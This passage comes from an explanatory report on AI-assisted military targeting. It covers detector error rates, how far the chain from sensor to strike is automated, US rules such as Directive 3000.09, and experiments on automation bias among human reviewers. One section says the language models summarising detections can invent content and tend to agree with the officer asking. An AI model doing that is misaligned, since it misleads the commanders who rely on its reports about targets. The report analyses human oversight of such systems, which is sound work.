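The repair works only when conditions, including the base rate, are similar to those in the labelled images. Suppose half of the test tiles contained a launcher, and reports with a score of 0.9 were right nine times in ten, giving nine real launchers for every false report. In the million-tile search, empty tiles are 9,999 times as common as tiles with launchers. If nothing else changes, there are now 9,999 false reports with a score of 0.9 for every nine real launchers, so only about one in 1,100 of these reports is right.

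Staff who know the new base rate can correct for this with the same arithmetic, but in the first weeks of a war they may have only a guess. An unfamiliar scene is a worse problem, because an ordinary detector has no separate score for unfamiliarity. It scores a snow-covered hay bale against the classes it learned, and can give the bale a high score as a tank if the two look enough alike. Nobody can measure how often this happens until people have labelled enough images of the new scene.

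Under a fixed rule such as "forward anything that scores above 0.9", the error rate changes with the weather, the terrain and the number of targets.

### From a truck to an enemy truck

So far, a report has counted as correct if the object was really there, but that may not be enough for a commander. A label such as "truck" describes an object's appearance. Whether a truck is military may also be visible, if it has a distinctive body or a gun mount. But appearance is not a reliable guide to military use, because an army can carry soldiers in an ordinary truck and a farmer can buy an old army one.

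Suppose a detector finds trucks in a town with 99 per cent precision, and one truck in 100 belongs to the enemy. If the detector is as likely to report an enemy truck as any other, about 1 per cent of its reports will concern an enemy truck. It identifies trucks very accurately, but its reports give the commander almost no information about whom the trucks serve.

During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, which draws on Manson's book. The attack killed two men. Their friend Barakat, who survived, told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detector was right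 that a vehicle was there, and its recall was better than that of the people watching, but the two sides dispute whether the men inside were fighters.

Buildings raise the same difficulty, since no sensor records what they are for. C4ISRNET (2018), a defence-technology news site, described telling a port from a shipyard as a new kind of problem for AI. Both have quays, cranes and ships, so an analyst has to consider how the parts fit together and what people do there over time. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the American technology think tank SCSP, credits imagery analysts with helping to identify Osama bin Laden's compound, a target that no detector could have had as a class in its training data.

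The US National Security Agency's Skynet program scored people in Pakistan by their phone records and travel to find couriers for terrorist groups. It gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to meet contacts for his reporting. The Danish report notes that the program had few known couriers to learn from, and that some people, including the agency, thought the algorithm had worked as designed. The algorithm may well have found the pattern it was designed to find, which a journalist and a courier can share.

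### When a language model summarises the detections

Manson says the language models in Maven don't find targets in the images. They answer questions about detections and can suggest what to do next, as in Palantir demonstrations that CSIS describes. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at NGA, said such models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Suggestions and interpretations like these are much harder to mark right or wrong than object labels.

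The public figures for this step are about speed. An unnamed NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, and GZERO Media (2026) reports a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. It also reports Manson's warning that people's ability to cross-check is eroding. Both figures come through Manson, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations, and neither comes with an error rate.

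A language model's summary can repeat the detector's mistakes. In the million-tile example, the model would receive 10,094 reported launchers, of which 95 are real. If the detector keeps mistaking one type of farm shed for a launcher, the false reports will cluster wherever farmers build that shed. If an analyst asks where launchers are gathering, the model may correctly find the cluster of reports but describe it as a military build-up. The analyst then reads a fluent paragraph instead of thousands of boxes and scores, and may have less reason to open the images.

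The model can also introduce its own mistakes. Manson mentions invented content and a tendency to agree with the person asking, so an officer who asks whether the enemy is massing near a river may be more likely to hear that it is. Small error rates add up over a long answer. A summary of 20 statements, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error if the errors are unrelated.

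Manson says developers can have a model check its answer before showing it. This check may remove a contradiction or an invented number, but if the model only rereads the list of detections, the check can't reveal that an object listed as a launcher is actually a shed.

Van Roo points out in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a personal newsletter, that mistakes are harder to trace when the language model also decides which other programs to run. If a summary puts an air-defence battery in the wrong town, the cause could be a false detection, a bad coordinate or a detector unsuited to the terrain. Staff can tell which only if the system has kept the original image, the score and a record of every step in between. Van Roo's accuracy estimates mix public figures with illustrative ones, so they can't fill the gap in the evidence.

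## Which steps run without a person, and which do the rules reserve for people?

"Automated targeting" can refer to software that sorts photographs or to software that fires a missile. This range covers seven steps: sorting and cueing, labelling, tracking, issuing a finished report, nominating a target, pairing it with a weapon, and approving the strike. Agencies and contractors have described software that carries out each of the first four without a person, at least some of the time. For nominating targets and pairing them with weapons, software suggests options and a person chooses. A person still approves the strike in the American systems that are publicly known, but the written rules protect human control of that step far better than human control of the earlier steps.

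### Sorting, labelling and tracking

Sorting determines which images an analyst opens, and cueing points the analyst or another sensor at a particular spot. NGA already uses computer vision to direct analysts to the images worth opening. Nobody approves each choice, because checking every rejected image would mean sorting by hand.

People have a larger role in labelling. According to CSIS, analysts remain responsible for validating labels in the Maven Smart System, and the software lets them do this quickly. But NGA's models produce millions of detections a day, more than its staff could check, so most labels must remain in place unless somebody objects. CSIS adds that software can largely take over counting vehicles or people in an image. A wrong count is harder to catch than a wrong label because a reader given "14 trucks" has to recount them to find the mistake.

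Tracking runs without a person approving each step, because at 30 frames a second someone would have to confirm 30 links between frames every second for each vehicle on the screen. If two white vans pass under a bridge together, the tracker may swap them, and the analyst then sees two unbroken lines, each leading to the wrong house. Armed Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

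### Reports that no person has touched

NGA also sends out finished intelligence that no person has worked on. Whitworth, then its director, told a technology conference that these products carry a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), as Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported. He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so they could ask questions about it.

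The label includes a matrix showing whether software interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Software that only distributes the product is delivering an analyst's interpretation, but when software interprets the image, its mistakes reach the reader without a person reviewing them. Software also writes the label, using information attached to the product, so an error in that information could produce a wrong label. NGA declined to release a picture of the label or its full wording, and Whitworth gave no figures for how many such products the agency issues or how often they are wrong.

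Whitworth said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". This principle is hard to apply when NGA releases a report, because one issued for general awareness can end up in a target file months later.

The Air Force's written rules are stricter and require a two-person review, so commanders may see, perhaps on the same map, an Air Force product that two people reviewed and an NGA product that nobody reviewed. Distribution to allies is also becoming automatic. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a Maven feature that tracks foreign disclosure rules and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks.

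### From a candidate to a strike

Nominating a target means proposing it for attack, which takes more than a correct label. A tank may be a wreck, or may stand beside a hospital. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person makes the nomination by selecting one of the targets that the software has detected. According to CSIS, Palantir demonstrated a further step in March 2026, in which detections from a drone's sensors went into Maven and an assistant built on a language model recommended what to do next. A company's demonstration is evidence of the software's capabilities, but it doesn't establish what military units allow the software to do.

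To pair the target with a weapon, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the user chooses among them. Software is better suited to this step than to judging what a building is for, because distance, fuel and time to strike can be measured.

Rozouvan's *Special Report*, from the defence publisher Janes, describes the most automated workflow on public record. It draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026 and reports that militaries can automate parts of the company's platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the system makes the remaining connections between sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In another example, given by a Palantir representative, the software sends a message over Link 16, a NATO data link, to an aircraft's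 fire-control computer, and the pilot then only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

Most of this account comes from the company that sells the software. Rozouvan also watched a demonstration and reported that some European militaries are ahead of others in automatically connecting sensors to weapons, but the free part of her article names none that has done so in combat. The account is good evidence that the technology can reduce the human role to a single approval. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told her that the system can adapt to how much a military wants to automate, within the law, so the remaining approval is the customer's choice rather than a technical limit.

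According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack.

It is harder to know how much thought goes into each approval in a war. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long each decision took, since staff had probably prepared and approved many of the targets beforehand, and several people could have worked at once.

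### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Russia's V2U attack drone may be autonomous under these definitions because it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, according to Just Security.

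The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though even officers have thought it does. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quoted him and called him "simply wrong". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported at the time.

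The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. In 2016 the American mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment changes with the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship against missiles may have only seconds to fire over open water, while a drone above a town with thousands of civilians may have an hour. But the vagueness would also make it hard for investigators to show that anyone had broken the rule.

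The directive's strongest safeguard is a review by senior officials before the Pentagon develops or fields certain autonomous weapons. But Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, pointed out that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. That statement predates much of today's autonomy.

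### Why most analysis falls outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A detector in an NGA data centre isn't part of a weapon, and neither is a language model that summarises its detections. In the Link 16 example, a pilot releases the missile, so a person has chosen to attack. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator selected the target, regardless of how much of the operator's information came from software.

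Just Security similarly criticizes definitions built around the weapon. In the Iran war, AI automated or advised on steps before and after the shot, so these definitions may no longer cover most of the autonomy.

The boundary is also unclear when a person selects a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, one of the directive's examples. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, software has to track and identify the ones from the original group, so whoever wrote that software has in effect helped decide which tanks the commander's approval covers.

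The Pentagon's general AI principles cover analysis as well as weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including testing and real-time monitoring. The tenets are not binding rules, as an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

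The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance data. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Monitoring is how a military would notice that a model had started to fail in new terrain. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

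The office responsible for enforcing the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were still incomplete.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever the source of the information behind it. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian person or object. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, revised in 2023, also calls for feasible precautions to verify targets.

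"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. A commander with two days to prepare and a clear image on file can ask an analyst to examine it, and would find it hard to justify not doing so. A platoon under rocket fire may have to act on a report from one sensor. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method or state that a person must examine the data. If a detector finds civilians whom analysts miss, using it may be part of doing everything feasible. But the duty rests on people, so a commander who relies on a confidence score probably needs a reason to trust it.

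Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an approved attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. When software has shortened the time between approval and launch to seconds, late evidence that the target is civilian, such as an image of a school bus, is useful only if it reaches someone who can still stop the weapon.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows how responsibility can disappear when the information behind a strike is wrong. An American aircraft hit the embassy during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The next year, a committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal concluded that the aircrew shouldn't bear responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because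 another agency had given them wrong information. A court could reason the same way if the wrong information came from a program. But the committee also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. Under that standard, a military that put untested detections into its target lists would have a case to answer before any strike went wrong.

### The June 2026 order

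The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has reissued the directive, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

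A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. He asked what the Pentagon would do to prevent that (Gallego, 2026).

The order requires testing and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. It also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This describes a human on the loop, and the unclassified text does not require a person to approve a detection, a report or a nomination.

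The order also rescinds a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance. A framework that accompanied the memorandum had barred agencies from circulating intelligence based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning readers. It had also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimate. These were among the few American rules aimed directly at analysis. The new order repeats neither, although the new governance policy and classified annex it commissioned might. NGA's label would have met the old warning requirement, but the agency may now be free to drop the label.

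### What Congress proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill five days after the order. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and give the phrase some content. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The draft also has provisions for:

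- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt
- a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records would matter most for analysis, because an investigator could use them to trace a bad target back to a false detection. It isn't certain that a detector for satellite images would count as a covered system. The testing requirement is relevant to deliberate interference, but the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft doesn't ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have.

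The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to take full advantage of them. The draft closely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes parts of another that Senator Mark Kelly had introduced.

None of it had become law by late November. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats blocked the motion in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, so the vote didn't measure support for the AI provisions. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212. Committee staff were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC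 Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

Both versions expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't finish the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the provisions would have a powerful sponsor in the next bill. In early December, without waiting for Congress, the Pentagon set out a schedule to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

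### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While Congress debated legal limits, the AI company Anthropic tried to keep limits in its contract with the Pentagon. Its model Claude had been the first from a leading AI company to run on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in July 2025 and had accepted terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026, according to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove those restrictions and allow "any lawful use".

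Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump separately ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with what CSIS called "mixed results so far".

Both sides publicly claimed to be defending human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that it wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions.

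The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting companies decide. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a supplier that withdrew during a war could put soldiers at risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the department had depended on one AI vendor and couldn't easily switch. The June order addresses that complaint by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or prevent its use.

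Anthropic's position looks stronger because a promise to stay within the law doesn't rule out the use that the department said it didn't want. Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. But a contract is a poor substitute for legislation because it binds only one supplier, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

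The dispute had little to do with ordinary intelligence analysis. CSIS cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied to a language model that summarises detections for an officer who then approves a strike.

### NATO, Britain, China and the United Nations

In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for responsible AI that cover analysis as well as weapons. They made a political commitment, which is not legally binding, to clear human responsibility and to systems whose workings people can understand and trace.

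Britain's 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. Like the American directive, it does not specify how much involvement is required. JSP 936, a British directive from 2024, applies to defence AI generally, including programs that only label images, and makes senior officials responsible for how each part of the ministry uses AI.

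China has told UN meetings that it favours a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It describes these as lethal weapons that act without human control throughout a mission, that nobody can stop once they start, and that strike indiscriminately. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, the ban would not cover one with an off switch. In 2024 China also agreed with the United States that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither position covers the analysis that precedes an ordinary strike.

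UN talks on autonomous weapons began more than a decade ago, and UN leaders wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reports that the talks have made modest progress but missed their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Since the talks concern weapons, a treaty might well not cover automated intelligence reports.

### A human decision based on an unreviewed report

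Suppose a satellite photographs a walled yard and no analyst opens the image. A detector labels two vehicles in the yard as missile launchers. The detections go out in a machine-generated report and appear on the Maven map. An officer asks the language model about threats nearby, and its answer includes "two launchers". A planner nominates the yard as a target, software ranks a nearby drone as the first choice for the strike, and a commander approves it after reading the nomination. Directive 3000.09 does not prevent this strike, even though no person has looked at the vehicles, because an operator selected the target and the commander formally made the decision.

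This is also circular reporting, because the report and the language model's answer come from the same detection. The commander can know this only if the nomination includes the detection's history. If the planner copies only the coordinates, the commander won't see NGA's label on the original report.

An automated report of no detections can be just as dangerous. Before approving the strike, the commander may ask whether there are civilians in the yard. If a detector has found no people, no one may be there, or everyone may be indoors. "No people detected" is accurate either way, but it supports the strike only if no one is there. Press accounts of the American inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, suggest that old records can mislead a commander in a similar way.

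The simplest remedy would be to require someone to open the image before anyone nominates a target. At one minute per image, checking the 1,000 targets an hour that Army leaders hope for would occupy 17 members of a 20-person cell full time. Even then, the person who opens the image will see a yellow box already drawn around the vehicles and may simply accept it.

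## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

Analysts who check a detector's bounding boxes also miss real objects and report false ones, at rates that can change with the time of day, their workload and what the software has just shown them. An agency that relies on human review therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong.

### How many errors get through

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, and m the chance that a reviewer misses an error the machine has made. Then

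share of outputs that are wrong and pass review = e × m.

Suppose software produces 1,000 labels and 10 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of those 100 errors misses 10, while one who catches 50 per cent misses 50.

Reviewers also reject correct labels. If the reviewer who catches half of the 100 errors also rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct labels, 45 real objects disappear from the map, and the total number of mistakes falls only from 100 to 95. Whether that is worth a day's work depends on how much worse it is to mark a launcher that isn't there than to miss a real one.

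An agency can easily underestimate m, because people and machines tend to make mistakes on the same images. It might test its analysts on a random sample of imagery, find that they get 90 per cent right, and assume that they will catch 90 per cent of the machine's errors. But many of those errors occur where cloud, netting or coarse resolution hides details the analyst needs too. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors are in clear images, where the reviewer catches 95 per cent, and 60 are in unclear ones, where the reviewer catches 40 per cent. The reviewer then misses 2 + 36 = 38 errors, nearly four times the 10 the agency expected. To measure m properly, the agency has to test reviewers on mistakes the machine has actually made.

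Some machine errors are easy for people to catch. If a detector labels a hay bale in a sharp image as a tank, almost any analyst who is paying attention and willing to overrule the software will catch the mistake.

### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory version of the job, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They were detecting far fewer double jumps by the end of the first half hour, and their performance then declined more slowly.

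A later review, *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cites a fall in detection of roughly 15 per cent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. The decline can begin within five minutes if the task is demanding enough, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a dispute since the 1960s over whether watchers become worse at telling a signal from the background or merely less willing to report one. They add a simpler possibility, that watchers may stop looking. A daydreaming watcher reports neither real signals nor false ones, and this is hard to tell apart from the other two explanations in the data.

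The practical findings are less disputed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. A commander would therefore probably do better to relieve a tired crew than to order it to concentrate.

These results apply most directly to an analyst watching a live feed or a person on the loop who may go hours without having to intervene. A reviewer working through a steady queue of alerts has more to do, but may still see very few real targets.

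### Why people miss rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of displays did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the displays held a target with searches in which targets were rarer. On average, rarity didn't measurably change people's ability to tell targets from other objects, but it made them demand more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Raising a detector's threshold has the same effect, but here the change happens without anyone deciding to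 make it. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift of 1.8 standard deviations may be too high.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. If mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets, changing the instructions to reviewers would help less than changing the job.

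The effect matters a great deal for the detector in the million-tile example, where fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts are real. The detector finds 95 of the 100 launchers, but if the reviewer dismisses 30 per cent of those real alerts, about 28 launchers are missed and the system as a whole finds 67.

When a machine is very accurate, its errors are harder for a reviewer to catch because they are rare. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the reviewer, who now sees few errors, misses 30 per cent of them instead of 10 per cent. In 1,000 outputs, the number of errors that pass review falls from ten to three. It would have fallen to one if the reviewer had stayed as alert as before. The better model is still worth having, but the reviewer now removes only seven errors per 1,000 outputs, compared with 90 before.

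### Deferring to the machine

People can also accept an error that is right in front of them because software produced it. The largest test of this automation bias in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

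Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a short list of identifying features. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten seconds for each of the easier ones and seven for each of the harder ones. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The experimenters varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

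Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

That reading may be right, but switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was correct, so a participant who switched might have been correcting an error. The participants also did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The study therefore shows how easily software can sway people who don't know the answer,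 but it is weaker evidence about people who do.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked at how often people followed wrong advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds, where they could see enough of the aircraft to check. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets did so in about 8 per cent of rounds and the civilians in about 18 per cent.

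Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They think the cadets' training explains the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT appeared in between. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly when practising, against 52 per cent for the civilians, although the adjustment should account for some of that gap.

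The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm advising in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. The same problem would make the 8 per cent somewhat too low, since wrong advice can't mislead a cadet who already has the wrong answer.

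Neither experiment tested what people do when the software flags nothing. An analyst who closes an image because the detector drew no boxes on it is also showing automation bias, but these results can't be used to estimate how common that is. The participants also didn't have months to get used to one system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen a detector be right all month has good reason to trust it, but is less prepared to catch its errors.

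### Minutes per target

How carefully a person can check depends first on how long they have. If n reviewers each spend h hours a day on review and k items arrive per day, each item gets

60 × n × h ÷ k minutes.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 342 a day. The size of the team that reviewed them isn't public, so the table below assumes 12 people who each spend six hours a day actually checking targets, for a total of 4,320 minutes a day.

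| Tempo | Items per day | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the first 38 days | 342 | 12.6 minutes |
| First 24 hours of the war | 1,000 | 4.3 minutes |
| Ten candidates checked for every target struck, at the average tempo | 3,420 | 76 seconds |
| The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, day and night | 24,000 | 11 seconds |

An analyst with 12 minutes can open the image, compare it with an older one and look up what the building was last used for. An analyst with 76 seconds only has time to see whether the box contains a vehicle. Eleven seconds is about as long as Horowitz and Kahn's volunteers had for each aircraft, and they didn't have to consider who might be nearby. If the rules require two people to check every item, the time available for each check halves.

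Klare also reports that Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". That isn't inevitable at the average tempo, because twelve minutes is enough for a real check. The danger is greater when the tempo peaks, and for targets that the software finds during the fighting. Evidence of what reviewers did with their time in actual strikes comes from investigations, not from calculations of the time available.

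### When review adds value

None of this means that human review is useless. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes from these experiments as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

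Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23, a small loss). The second result depended heavily on which was better. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, using the same design for two tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, while people with the AI's advice reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time, and people with the AI's advice reached 69 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also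 good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Whether human review improves the analysis of military imagery probably depends on whether analysts are more accurate than the model. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Army analysts recognised tanks 84 per cent of the time and Maven 60 per cent. If those figures are right, review should have helped a lot. NGA's director claimed the same year that the agency's models now matched or exceeded people, in which case a person with the power to overrule them could make the labels less accurate. The effect of review could also differ between a clear desert and a snowy wood, so an agency would have to measure it in each setting.

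The averages probably understate the value of review in targeting, for two reasons. First, in most of the experiments, the person and the AI each made a complete decision about the same problem. But a military analyst may have information that the detector lacks, such as a signals report from that morning or knowledge that a yard belongs to a school. Second, accuracy counts all errors equally, but a commander may be willing to lose several correct labels to prevent one strike on a family.

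Dividing the work may also help, so that software finds the vehicles and a person judges what the yard is for. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

### From students to analysts

Most of the people in these experiments were students, online workers or members of the public, but experience doesn't seem to help much in finding rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

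The size of the effect in an intelligence centre is harder to predict. Many experiments tell people after every display whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes them more reluctant to report a target, presumably because they are nearly always told that nothing was there. Analysts seldom learn the truth so quickly, which should make the effect smaller for them. But the effect grows as targets become rarer, and a launcher in one tile out of 10,000 is far rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of displays.

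The cadets' results give some reason for optimism about automation bias, but they were answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, without fatigue or a commander waiting for the answer. Comparable experiments on working imagery analysts are hard to find in the open literature, so any figure for m in a real targeting cell is a guess unless the cell has measured it.

### Which remedies work

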